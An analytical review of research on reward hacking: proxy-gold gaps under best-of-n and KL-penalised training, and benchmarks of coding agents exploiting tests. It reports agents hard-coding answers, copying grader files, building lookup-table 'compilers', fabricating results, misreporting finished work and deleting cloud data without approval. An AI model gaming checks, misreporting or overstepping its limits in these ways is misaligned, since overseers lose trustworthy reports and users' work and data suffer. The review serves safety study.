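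Suppose that 1,000 candidates include one exploit with a proxy score of 1, and the others have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. Ordinary best-of-n always picks the exploit. With λ = 5, soft best-of-n picks it about 0.5% of the time, and the chosen answers still have an average proxy score of about 0.81. Both methods search the same number of candidates and find the exploit, so a search that finds exploits more often need not select them more often. However, soft selection will also usually pass over an excellent honest answer.

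Khalaf and colleagues also propose Best-of-Poisson, which chooses the number of draws at random around a set average. If proxy scores are evenly distributed, its results come within 0.007 nats of the ideal outcome of training with a KL penalty. Researchers can therefore use it to study different strengths of optimisation with little compute, instead of training a new model for each.

### A goal that is also a model

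In nearly all of these experiments, the "goal" is a score given by another AI model. A decline in this gold score shows that the optimised system's answers have become worse by that model's standard, which may not match people's judgements.

In one example, Gao and colleagues asked a language model what is full of holes but still holds water, and used a proxy with 12 million parameters to select among its answers.

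| Draws | Answer chosen | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold model rated the pothole above the sponge, the usual answer to the riddle, so someone who trusted the gold score would conclude that 30,000 draws had produced the best answer in the table. The scores for this one question also vary irregularly, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions.

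Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their experiment leaves out the gap between ratings and what people want. The experiment may also make the proxies look better than they would in practice, or at least different, because gold and proxy models with similar designs may make similar mistakes.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, applied the design to creative writing, where nobody can check an answer mechanically. Their gold judge had 32 billion parameters and learned from votes on stories posted to Reddit. It agreed with the votes on 79% of the story pairs in a separate test set. People wrote all of those stories, so the figure does not show how well the judge would rate stories by a model that had learned to write in new ways during training.

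The proxies were smaller judges trained to imitate the gold judge. Some wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, while others answered directly. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of stories at every size. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the writing models trained with direct judges reached higher gold ratings.

A judge's accuracy before optimisation was a poor guide to how it would behave as a proxy under optimisation. One writing model trained with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge rose to an Elo rating of 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. (Elo ratings are calculated from the results of many head-to-head comparisons.) At step 460, a writing model trained with an off-the-shelf reasoning judge, which was much less accurate on the fixed set, was rated 542. The writing model trained with the direct judge of the same size peaked at 961.

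Raychev and colleagues also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so the written reasoning itself may not be the cause. The gold judge was also a direct judge, so it may have favoured outputs that direct judges rate highly. A limited check with a different judge was inconclusive.

### Does a KL penalty do more than slow things down?

Adding a KL penalty to training brings these experiments closest to separating pace from strength, because the proxy score then takes more steps to rise. If the harm depends only on how high the proxy score gets, the penalty should delay the harm without changing it.

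In the runs by Gao and colleagues, the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved, whatever the penalty. A stronger penalty made the gold score settle earlier, much as stopping the run early would. Unlike early stopping, however, the penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance, and so widened the proxy gap. Gao and colleagues cautioned that these results might be sensitive to their training settings.

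*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) made a more direct comparison using image generators. One reward checked whether a picture contained the right objects in the right number and colours. The models learned to score well on it with simplified scenes and missing backgrounds. When the reward was a model of human taste, they repeated a few styles and colours.

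A KL penalty slowed the growth of the reward, but runs with and without the penalty showed similar shortcuts once they reached comparable rewards. Liang and colleagues concluded that the penalty "primarily changes the optimization timescale".

This is the best available evidence that pace alone changes when a failure occurs but not what it looks like, though it is thin. Liang and colleagues describe the similarity in words, without counting the shortcuts at matched rewards or measuring how bad they were. They varied progress per training step rather than steps per hour. Even so, the slower climb leaves more steps in which somebody can notice the missing backgrounds and stop the run.

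Adding a second reward helped more than the penalty did. When Liang and colleagues rewarded pictures both for showing the correct objects and for appealing to human taste, the pictures kept their backgrounds for longer. With enough further training, the model could still come to rely on shortcuts.

The mathematics of the penalty explains why it cannot repair a proxy, but also why it can sometimes do more than delay. *GARDO* (2025), another paper on image generators, uses a standard result about where penalised training ends up if it runs to completion. For any two outputs,

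final ratio of probabilities = starting ratio × exp(difference in proxy score / penalty strength).

If an exploit and an honest output are equally common at the start, only a difference in their proxy scores can make one more common than the other. Suppose the exploit scores 1 point more. With a penalty strength of 0.1, it ends up about 22,000 times as common as the honest output. If it starts out one-millionth as common, the same penalty leaves it about 2% as common. Halving the penalty would then make it about 485 times as common.

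A strong enough penalty can therefore permanently suppress a rare exploit, which a slowdown alone could not do. Liang and colleagues compared runs that had reached similar rewards, so their comparison provides little evidence about runs that a heavy penalty keeps from reaching those rewards. The calculation also shows how a modest change in the penalty can make a rare exploit the usual behaviour.

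Other evidence suggests that how a model reaches a proxy score matters, as well as the score itself. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) tested a method that periodically resets the reference model, from which the penalty measures distance, to the latest version of the model in training. In theory, k rounds of this should give the same result as one run with a penalty 1/k as strong, because each round multiplies the probabilities by the same exponential factor. After 1,200 steps, the proxy rewards were roughly similar, but the gold reward was significantly higher with the resets. The paper attributes the difference to the course of training. Runs with similar proxy scores can therefore differ in gold reward, which is a reason to be cautious about generalising from the image experiments.

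Staying close to the starting model can also make results worse when that model already uses exploits. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training alone was reducing exploits below their starting level. Strengthening the KL penalty cancelled that reduction and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

### Loopholes that take longer to find

A developer can also slow the failure by making the exploit harder to use. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on difficult mathematics problems and put the correct answer in each prompt. The reward depended only on the final answer, so the model could earn it by copying that answer.

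They then disguised the hint as a calculation. For example, the prompt might give 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12. They compared a plain hint with versions that took one, two or three steps of reasoning, or "hops", to decode.

With the plain hint, the model earned almost the maximum reward within a few training steps. Each extra hop increased the training it needed to learn the exploit, but the reward eventually came close to 1.0 in all four versions.

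An exploit that is harder to find therefore takes more steps, though perhaps not proportionally more. In best-of-n, an exploit that is ten times as rare takes about ten times as many draws to find. Training can take less than ten times as many steps, because each reward for a trick makes the trick more likely. In the formula for penalised training, a rise of only 2.3 in the ratio of score difference to penalty strength offsets an exploit being ten times as rare at the start. If training continues to compound in this way, making an exploit much rarer may delay it only modestly. Wang and colleagues did not measure how rare each version of the trick was at the start, so their experiment cannot confirm this.

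They take the result as evidence that a model will exploit a loophole when that is easier than solving the task. But all four hints were easier to decode than the problems were to solve. A stronger test would keep adding hops until the hint was harder to decode than the problem was to solve, and check whether the model went back to doing the mathematics.

A larger model that read the written reasoning could often catch the harder, multi-step exploits, because the model in training had to write out the calculation to decode the hint. The larger model often missed use of the plain hint, which the model in training could exploit without mentioning it. In a related experiment, the KL measure rose in much the same way for models that exploited the hint and models that had none to exploit, so it didn't distinguish them. If this pattern holds elsewhere, complicated loopholes will take models longer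 to find and be easier for people to detect than simple ones.

None of these studies varied only how fast the optimiser ran. They measured optimisation in draws, training steps or nats, and nobody repaired the proxy in response to what happened during a run. The extra steps needed to learn a disguised loophole help an overseer only if they take enough time. Suppose a model needs 5 training steps to learn to copy a plain hint and 50 to learn to copy a disguised one, and an engineer checks the run after an hour. At 10 steps an hour, the engineer will find the model using only the plain hint and will have time to fix the disguised one before the model learns it. At 100 steps an hour, the model will already have learned both.

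## Experiments that compare weaker and stronger agents

Unlike running one system for longer, replacing it with a more capable one changes skill and reach. It also changes how well the system could do the task as intended. Gao and colleagues saw almost no effect on the proxy gap when they replaced one language model with a larger one, but an earlier experiment on much smaller agents had shown a strong effect.

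Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, used reinforcement learning to train agents in four simulated settings: driving cars on a highway, setting social-distancing rules during a COVID epidemic, giving insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxies for these settings. Some gave too little weight to something that mattered, some measured the wrong thing, and one covered only part of the road. They trained neural networks of different sizes on each proxy and scored them on the goal. The largest network had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the setting.

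### The car that stopped merging

In one traffic simulation, the agent controls a car that has to merge from a slip road on to a busy highway. The goal is mainly a short average journey time, but the proxy is average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks learned to keep the car stopped on the slip road. The highway traffic no longer had to brake, so average speed rose, but the average journey took longer because the people in the stopped car were stuck.

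An invented example shows how average speed can rise while the average journey gets longer. Suppose 20 cars each have 2.4 km to go. If the agent's car merges, all 20 travel at 24 metres per second and arrive after 100 seconds. If it waits on the slip road for ten minutes, the other 19 can travel at 26 metres per second and arrive after 92 seconds. During the wait, the average speed of all 20 cars, including the stationary one, is 24.7 metres per second instead of 24, but the average journey takes 122 seconds instead of 100.

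The switch from merging to stopping happened abruptly at a certain network size. The proxy score jumped and the goal score dropped sharply, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. Tests on only the smaller networks would have given little warning. Even a small network should be able to stand still, so the larger ones were probably better at discovering that stopping raised the proxy score, although the experiment doesn't establish this.

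Across the nine proxies, the goal score fell as networks grew in five cases, and in four of those the fall was abrupt. In the other four cases it didn't fall. One of the harmless proxies rewarded the Riverraid agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the goal was the game's own score. Larger networks flew better and passed more checkpoints, so they did well on both. (Some agents did find a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where nothing could hit it.)

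The count of five also depends on how the goal is defined. In the diabetes setting, the proxy was medical risk and the goal was the patient's total cost. Larger networks reduced the risk further but used so much more insulin that the treatment cost more overall. At the paper's prices of $1,350 for a hospital visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, avoiding one visit saves enough to buy about 4,200 extra units. A patient who cared more about safety than money would call the larger network an improvement. In the epidemic setting, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier and kept both infections and restrictions low on average. This counted as a failure because the goal included the political backlash from restricting people before hospitals had visibly filled up. The traffic cases are more convincing because leaving drivers stuck on a slip road is clearly a bad outcome.

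Most of the harmful proxies were positively correlated with the goal. Pan and colleagues also tested whether an observer could spot bad agents by measuring how much their actions differed from those of a small, trusted agent. One such detector ranked a bad agent above an acceptable one 89% of the time in a traffic bottleneck, but only 45% of the time in the epidemic, where guessing would have given 50%. As with KL divergence, a large difference in behaviour did not reliably indicate harm.

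### Training time, precision and information

Network size was the main thing that Pan and colleagues varied, but they also tested three other kinds of strength in one setting each.

Training an agent for longer increases its search effort. In Riverraid, with a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth flying, the goal score first rose with the proxy score and then fell. The comparison of network sizes had shown no such fall as capacity increased with this kind of proxy.

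Finer control of the car's acceleration gives the agent more actions to choose from. To test the effect of this, the researchers rounded the agent's chosen acceleration to coarser or finer steps. Finer steps left the proxy score about the same but lowered the goal score. Better information had a similar but weaker effect. When the simulated authorities tested more people for COVID, the agent's proxy score barely changed and its goal score fell slightly.

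None of these experiments tested speed of action. Pan and colleagues illustrate why precision matters with a hypothetical car that corrects its course every millisecond instead of every second, which is a difference in speed. But their experiment varied how precisely the agent could set its acceleration, not how often.

### Stronger programmers with smaller gaps

Four years later, a study of agents that write software found that stronger models did better on the goal. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) sets 30 programming tasks, from a file parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent receives a written specification and visible tests, which it can use to check and improve its program. A second, hidden set of tests stands in for the goal.

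The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine features. For a database, the visible tests might check separately that the program can join two tables, group the rows and filter the groups. A hidden test might combine all three operations in a single query. The specification requires such combinations to work, so a correct program should pass both sets. The proxy gap is the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate.

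Nearly all the models passed nearly all the visible tests. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, passed more of the hidden tests, so they had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden scores. But even the strongest models had gaps. In one comparison, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on the frontier model Opus 4.6, had gaps of about 43 to 48 percentage points.

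Longer programs had larger gaps. The worst gap was 21 points among programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000 lines. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in length. Individual runs varied widely around this trend.

Longer searches often widened the gap. Each agent worked inside an outer program that decided which version of the code to develop next. The typical gap never closed as the number of steps grew. For Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it started fairly small and increased later in the search, and the worst gaps often grew too. Codex had its largest gap when the program kept the version with the best visible score, but OpenCode, an open-source agent, had a smaller gap with that method than when the program branched out from several versions.

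In one run, more search led to a worse result. The task was to write a compiler, which translates C programs into machine instructions. Codex first wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the run, it put the visible test programs through an existing compiler, saved the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and produced a "compiler" that looked up the answers. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The outer program chose it for its higher visible score. A shorter search would have delivered the real compiler, despite its poor performance.

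### Why ability and search effort can point in opposite directions

A simple calculation, again with invented probabilities, shows how both of SpecBench's results can hold. Suppose the search keeps the version with the highest visible score, and a lookup table always scores 97%. A weak agent never writes a genuine compiler that scores above 53%, and it has a 1% chance of producing the table at each step. The chance that the search has selected the table is 10% after 10 steps and 63% after 100.

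A stronger agent might be five times as likely to think of the table at each step, and over 100 steps it will almost certainly do so. But it is also better at writing an honest compiler, and if that compiler passes 99% of the visible tests, the search will never choose the table.

On a harder task, where the stronger agent's honest program scores below 97%, this protection disappears. The stronger agent's search is more likely than not to have chosen the table by step 14, compared with about step 70 for the weaker agent. Extra skill can therefore reduce the harm on tasks that an agent can nearly complete, but increase it on harder tasks.

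### Gaming or unfinished work?

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but their inspection of the programs suggests that most of it came from mistakes an honest programmer could easily make. Deliberate exploits such as the lookup table were rare. More often, the agent had written each feature separately, and the features did not work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because its grouping code could not use columns from a joined table.

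A C compiler that nobody had optimised for SpecBench also passed more of the benchmark's visible tests (97.8%) than its hidden ones (83.3%). Claude Opus 4.6 had written the compiler's 186,000 lines under human supervision, using a different collection of tests. Most of the compiler's failures came from accepting invalid programs instead of rejecting them, which the tests used during development did not cover. Those tests were an incomplete proxy, but the gap did not come from exploiting SpecBench's visible tests.

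The gap can also make a bad program look good, because a program that fails every test has a gap of zero. Reports of the gap should therefore always include the hidden pass rate.

Adding visible tests that combined features had mixed results. The database gap shrank from 35 points to 9, so the agent could do that work once the tests covered it. The compiler gap grew by 25 points, and several other gaps barely changed. Zhao and colleagues suggest that some combinations are hard to get right. SpecBench is therefore good evidence that stronger models write more complete software, but weak evidence that they are less prone to cheating.

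The same problem affects an earlier study that Zhao and colleagues attach to the paper. Agents tried to speed up 43 small programs for graphics chips, and the proxy was how fast each program ran in isolation. The share that ran faster in isolation without speeding up the training of a full model rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. Some of those programs contained tricks, but others may have been real improvements that were too small or too narrow to help. Claude Opus 4.5 produced such results in 84.0% of cases and GPT-5.1-Codex in 70.5%, but GPT-5.1-Codex had the larger average gap, so which agent did worse depends on whether failures are ranked by frequency or size.

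### Ability and propensity

An agent uses an exploit only if it can find one and is inclined to use it. The chance of a run that uses an exploit is

chance of finding it × chance of using it once found.

The second factor is propensity, or how often an agent uses the exploits it finds. An agent that finds exploits in half its runs but uses only 1% of them cheats in 0.5% of runs. One that finds exploits in only 5% of runs but uses half of them cheats in 2.5% of runs, five times as often.

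*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave agents 154 hard problems from programming contests and put most of the test answers in a file that the agent could read and edit. Copying answers from a file takes little skill, so differences in cheating between agents should mostly reflect their propensity to cheat and how often they fail to solve the problems honestly.

On the 145 problems with sound tests, Codex, running on GPT-5, wrote test answers into its program in 0.7% of cases, and Claude Code, running on Sonnet 4, did so in 2.1%. Google's Gemini CLI never did, although it altered the test file once. Claude Code tried to cheat more often than Codex, but in most of its attempts the program still failed some visible tests.

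The other nine problems had faulty tests that could reject correct answers. Codex hard-coded the answers on four of them, Claude Code on three and Gemini on two. Nine problems are too few to rank the agents, and it is debatable whether matching an unfair test counts as cheating. Still, the contrast between the two sets of problems suggests that the same system can be much more likely to use an exploit when a correct solution may fail the tests.

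Gabor and colleagues also tested older and newer models in the same set-up, including models as recent as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no significant trend in cheating over time. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, cheating declined as the models became more capable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stood out for cheating on problems with sound tests, while o4-mini and GPT-5 cheated more on problems with faulty tests. A fixed set of problems gets easier for each new generation of models, so Gabor and colleagues could not rule out that cheating had only moved to harder tasks.

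### Similar success rates, different exploit rates

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) shows the effect of training on propensity more clearly. It gave 13 models longer jobs, such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up code. In one job, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps if done properly. The model instead listed the folder, found a file of answers meant for the grading program, and copied them out in two steps.

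The most informative comparison is between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which have the same design and initial training on text. V3's later training relied mainly on example answers, and R1-Zero's on reinforcement learning. V3 used exploits in 0.6% of attempts and R1-Zero in 13.9%, or roughly 2 and 38 exploits in about 275 scored attempts each. R1-Zero's exploit rate was higher in every type of job, by 11.7 to 15.1 percentage points. Their success rates were much closer, at 77.8% for V3 and 81.2% for R1-Zero.

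The 95% confidence intervals, 0.1% to 2.6% and 10.0% to 18.5%, do not overlap. They are calculated as if each step of a job were an independent observation, so they are too narrow if the steps of one job tend to go wrong together. A larger limitation is that all of the later training differed between the two models, and Thaman does not claim to have isolated reinforcement learning as the cause. The comparison still shows that models with the same base model and similar success rates can differ greatly in how often they cheat.

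Models from different developers show this too. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 88.5% of attempts and o3 in 87.9%, but o3 used exploits in 11.8% and Opus in none. Success is an imperfect measure of honest ability, because an answer copied from the grader's file still counts as correct. Even so, inability probably doesn't explain why Opus 4.5 used no exploits, since it could very likely list the contents of a folder.

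Thaman points out that at all four developers, the models with more emphasis on reinforcement learning and reasoning had higher exploit rates. This is suggestive, but the models also differ in age, size and training data, and it is not always obvious which model in a pair is more focused on reasoning. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet counts as the more reasoning-focused model in its pair, although the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 can also reason.

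Thaman reduced exploits without changing the models, by restricting the agents' access to files, protecting the grading code and checking intermediate steps more strictly. The exploit rate across all models fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%.

### Harder tasks and harder exploits

Thaman also made the tasks harder to solve honestly while leaving the same exploits available. The hard versions had more data, tighter limits on time and memory, and misleading files. Honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12, and all 13 models cheated more than on the original versions.

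| Model | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The increases for the two Claude models are too small to be reliable individually, but all 13 models showed an increase, which is unlikely to be chance. Not cheating on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model won't cheat on difficult ones. Linking tasks together had a similar effect. Cheating was rare in chains of one or two tasks and rose sharply at five, where the agent first had to produce something it could not check itself.

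A second experiment, with a different design, had a similar result. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted exploits in text-based games so that a program could detect their use. For example, a folder might contain a file with the solution, or the game's source code might contain a bug that allows illegal moves. They made three puzzles harder by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle, adding discs to the Tower of Hanoi, and shuffling a sliding-tile puzzle more thoroughly. Most of the five models used the exploits more as the puzzles got harder.

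When Roth and colleagues made the exploit harder to use, the agent used it less. At the easiest level, the instructions gave the location of the solution file. At harder levels the file lay deeper among decoy folders, and at the hardest it was encrypted, with the key in another folder. Whether an agent cheats seems to depend on how much effort cheating takes compared with playing properly, and a more capable agent finds both easier.

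Their main comparison covered 12 models and 21 games. If capability alone drove cheating, the better players should have cheated more. The correlation between a model's exploit rate and its win rate in games without exploits is only about 0.3, and it falls below 0.1 without the weakest player, Gemma 4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4 used exploits at nearly the same rate, 9.5% and 9.0%, but won 58.3% and 39.6% of their honest games. (Honest win rates are a little unfair to compare, because a model that cheats mainly when it is losing removes its hardest games from the average.)

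How often a model used an exploit also depended on the kind of exploit. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's secret instructions in 60% of the trials that allowed it, but opened the solution file in only 10%. For o3 the figures were 0% and 29.1%. A model's exploit rate on one kind of task is therefore a poor guide to its rate on another. Some of the behaviour the program flagged may have been innocent, since the instructions did not forbid opening files and an agent might open them while exploring. Repeated use is harder to explain this way, and in series of ten Wordle games, a model that had used the exploit once almost always used it again, much as the earlier calculation of damage after discovery assumed.

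### Size within one family of models

Comparing models of different sizes from one family, all trained the same way, avoids many of the differences between commercial models. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with four versions of Qwen3-VL, a model that handles pictures and text. The models had to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. One reward depended only on the form of the response and strongly favoured refusals. A better reward also depended on how the response compared with a reference answer. A much larger model then judged how often the trained models had gamed the reward.

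| Parameters | Form only | Form and answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% |

Larger models gamed both rewards less, but under the cruder reward most of the improvement came by 8 billion parameters, and going to 32 billion hardly helped. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on the better reward did better than a 32-billion-parameter model trained on the cruder one. Training on the cruder reward also did widespread harm to the largest model. The judge preferred that model's responses from before reinforcement learning in 54.9% of comparisons. The judge belonged to the same family as the models, so it may have missed errors that they share.

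The effect of model size also depended on the training method. In a stress test, Yao and colleagues highly rewarded one exact refusal phrase and penalised everything else. With DAPO, the rate of gaming fell from 67.2% at 2 billion parameters to 45.5% at 8 billion. With RLOO, it stayed at 67% to 68%. Only the phrase earned a positive reward, so a lower rate in this test may partly mean that the model had learned the proxy less thoroughly.

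Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, tried to measure a model's ability to exploit a flawed reward separately from its use of that ability. They had noticed that larger models trained on such a reward began to reason explicitly about the reward and how to satisfy it. They trained models from one family, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on programming problems with faulty tests. For example, a program could pass by returning an object that evaluates as equal to anything.

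At several points in training, the researchers asked the model whether a given program was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how it might get past them. The model improved on these questions in that order, before it began cheating regularly. In one example, the model at first sorts a list honestly. Later it submits the all-equal object, apparently believing that this solves the problem. By step 140 it acknowledges that the object sorts nothing, but submits it because the tests will accept it. By the end of the main experiment, 86% of submissions passed the faulty tests and only 12% passed the sound ones.

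When Beigi and colleagues switched to a sound reward, open cheating declined, but the model could still explain how to cheat. Cheating quickly returned when they restored the faulty tests. A low exploit rate therefore does not rule out a high ability to exploit, although the ability scores come from AI judges and may contain errors.

### Which comparisons confuse ability with propensity

These results are compatible because a more capable agent is more likely both to find an exploit and to succeed without one. Its training largely determines which it does when it can do either. Nothing in the traffic agents' training discouraged stopping the car, so training reinforced stopping as the best way to raise the proxy score. Commercial language models can often do the task without cheating, and their developers usually try to train them not to cheat.

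Suppose two models cheat only when honest work fails, and then use half of the exploits they find. The weaker model's honest work fails on 40% of tasks, and it finds an exploit in 20% of those, so it cheats on 4% of all tasks. The stronger model's honest work fails on only 10%, and it finds an exploit in 60% of those, so it cheats on 3%. The stronger model looks slightly safer on these tasks, but it would cheat on 12% of harder tasks where its honest work fails 40% of the time, even with the same propensity to cheat and the same skill at finding exploits.

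This is the situation that Gabor and colleagues could not rule out, and other comparisons mix the factors in different ways.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What remains mixed together |
|---|---|---|
| Network sizes in Pan and colleagues | Setting and proxy | Skill and reach |
| Models in Zhao and colleagues | Tasks and tests | Honest ability, propensity and developer |
| V3 and R1-Zero in Thaman | Design and initial training | Every part of later training |
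| Standard and hard tasks in Thaman | Model and available exploits | Difficulty, time pressure and extra checks |
| Model sizes in Yao and colleagues | Model family, reward and training method | Honest ability and skill at finding exploits |

A cleaner test would train several sizes of one model in the same way and give each one tasks that it can complete honestly about half the time. It would record separately whether the model noticed an exploit and whether it used the exploit. If the larger models noticed more exploits but used the same share of those they noticed, the increase in cheating would come from ability. If they used a different share, propensity would have changed with size despite the identical training method.

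## Frontier AI agents under evaluation

Evaluators of the newest commercial agents have much less control than that test would require, because they receive finished models that differ in size, training and ability to complete tasks without cheating, all at the same time. In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. The model cheated so often that METR could not even reliably estimate how capable it was.

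### When exploits distort the measure of ability

METR usually summarises a model's ability as a time horizon. It gives the model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day, and estimates the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a horizon of two hours has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours.

METR counted a run as cheating if the model raised its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task did not allow. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness (the program that lets a model use tools and act step by step).

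The estimated time horizon depended heavily on what METR did with those runs.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is about 24 times the lowest. METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, a 24-fold increase would take about 18 months.

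No way of scoring runs in which a model cheats is clearly right. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails two and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% if the evaluator discards the five runs. The 30% figure is too low if the model could have solved some of the five honestly, and the 80% figure counts work the model didn't do. The 60% figure is fair only if the model would have solved the discarded tasks as often as the others, and it is too high if the model cheats mainly when it is stuck. Discarding runs also wastes data, and in METR's case it left none for several of the most informative long tasks.

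It is hard to find out whether stronger models cheat more, because cheating also affects their measured ability. An undetected exploit counts as a success, so a model that cheats well looks stronger than it is. If detected exploits count as failures, a model can look weaker than it is, because it loses credit even on tasks it could have solved honestly. A chart of cheating against measured ability could therefore slope upwards or downwards even if honest ability had no influence on cheating.

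METR believed that GPT-5.6 Sol's ability in software and research was not significantly beyond the state of the art. Its own measurement was unreliable, so it relied on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* noted that, under the standard method, the model roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6 and fell short of Claude Mythos. If METR was right, the record cheating rate came without a comparable jump in ability, which suggests that the model's propensity to cheat, rather than its ability, explains much of the rate. But METR also warned that the prompts in a harness and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate depends partly on the test.

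METR did this work under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve the published text. METR said it had not changed any conclusions as a result, but advised readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR's next capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported in November that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. The update added longer and more open-ended tasks, including some that people had to score. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of them useful, Newsroom America reported. Human scoring removes the automatic test that an agent might exploit, but an agent can still try to impress the judges. The weak results do not show that earlier scores came from cheating, because designing an evaluation takes different skills from writing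 a program to a specification.

### Longer tasks

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the findings of its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, which examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In some runs on long tasks that had appeared successful, the agent had cheated. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power, except in artificial scenarios.

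Task length alone could explain some of this cheating. If an agent has a 0.2% chance of using an exploit at each step, it will do so at least once in about 4% of 20-step tasks and 33% of 200-step tasks. Long tasks also tend to be hard, and Thaman found that agents generally cheated more when a task became harder, as did Roth and colleagues. To separate the effects of length and difficulty, an evaluator could compare a long series of easy steps with a short but difficult problem.

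The share of apparent successes that involve cheating can also rise while the rate of cheating stays the same. Suppose an agent cheats successfully in 5% of runs, whatever the length of the task, and succeeds honestly in 90% of runs on short tasks and 20% of runs on long ones. Cheating then accounts for about 5% of apparent successes on short tasks (5 of every 95) and 20% on long tasks (5 of every 25). The 20% figure is the right one for somebody deciding whether to trust a completed long task, but it does not mean that the agent cheats four times as often on long tasks.

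More capable agents also tend to get longer tasks. METR found that agents could already complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. If people trust a new model with longer tasks, it may cheat more than its predecessor even if both are equally likely to cheat on any given task. A fair comparison therefore requires testing both models on the same tasks.

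### Successive models from OpenAI

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a method for comparing misconduct in old and new models. OpenAI takes records of real use, cuts each one off at some point, and has both models continue from there. An automated monitor then checks each continuation for misconduct.

In ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented what work it had completed about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. But when OpenAI staff used it for coding, it was more likely than GPT-5.5 was to do something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. Transformer put the rate of such actions at about one in 400 coding tasks.

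Many of these actions are not exploits, because deleting the wrong data doesn't raise a score. But OpenAI also saw the model cheat on tasks and fabricate research results. In one case, it wrote in a research draft that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew it had not.

Both models started from the same points, so the increase cannot be explained by the new model getting harder assignments. OpenAI suspected that the increase came partly from the model being more persistent at the highest settings for reasoning effort, which control how much it thinks about a problem. Prompts that stressed persistence could strengthen the effect. Reasoning effort is a form of search effort, so the newer model may have searched for longer as well as having different abilities and propensities, and the comparison does not separate these effects.

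The simulation was also imperfect because another model had to imitate the responses of the agents' software tools. Still, it was fairly realistic. A judge trying to tell real records from simulated ones mistook the simulated record for the real one 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. OpenAI also saw a similar increase when it monitored the model's actual use inside the company.

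### Successive models from Anthropic

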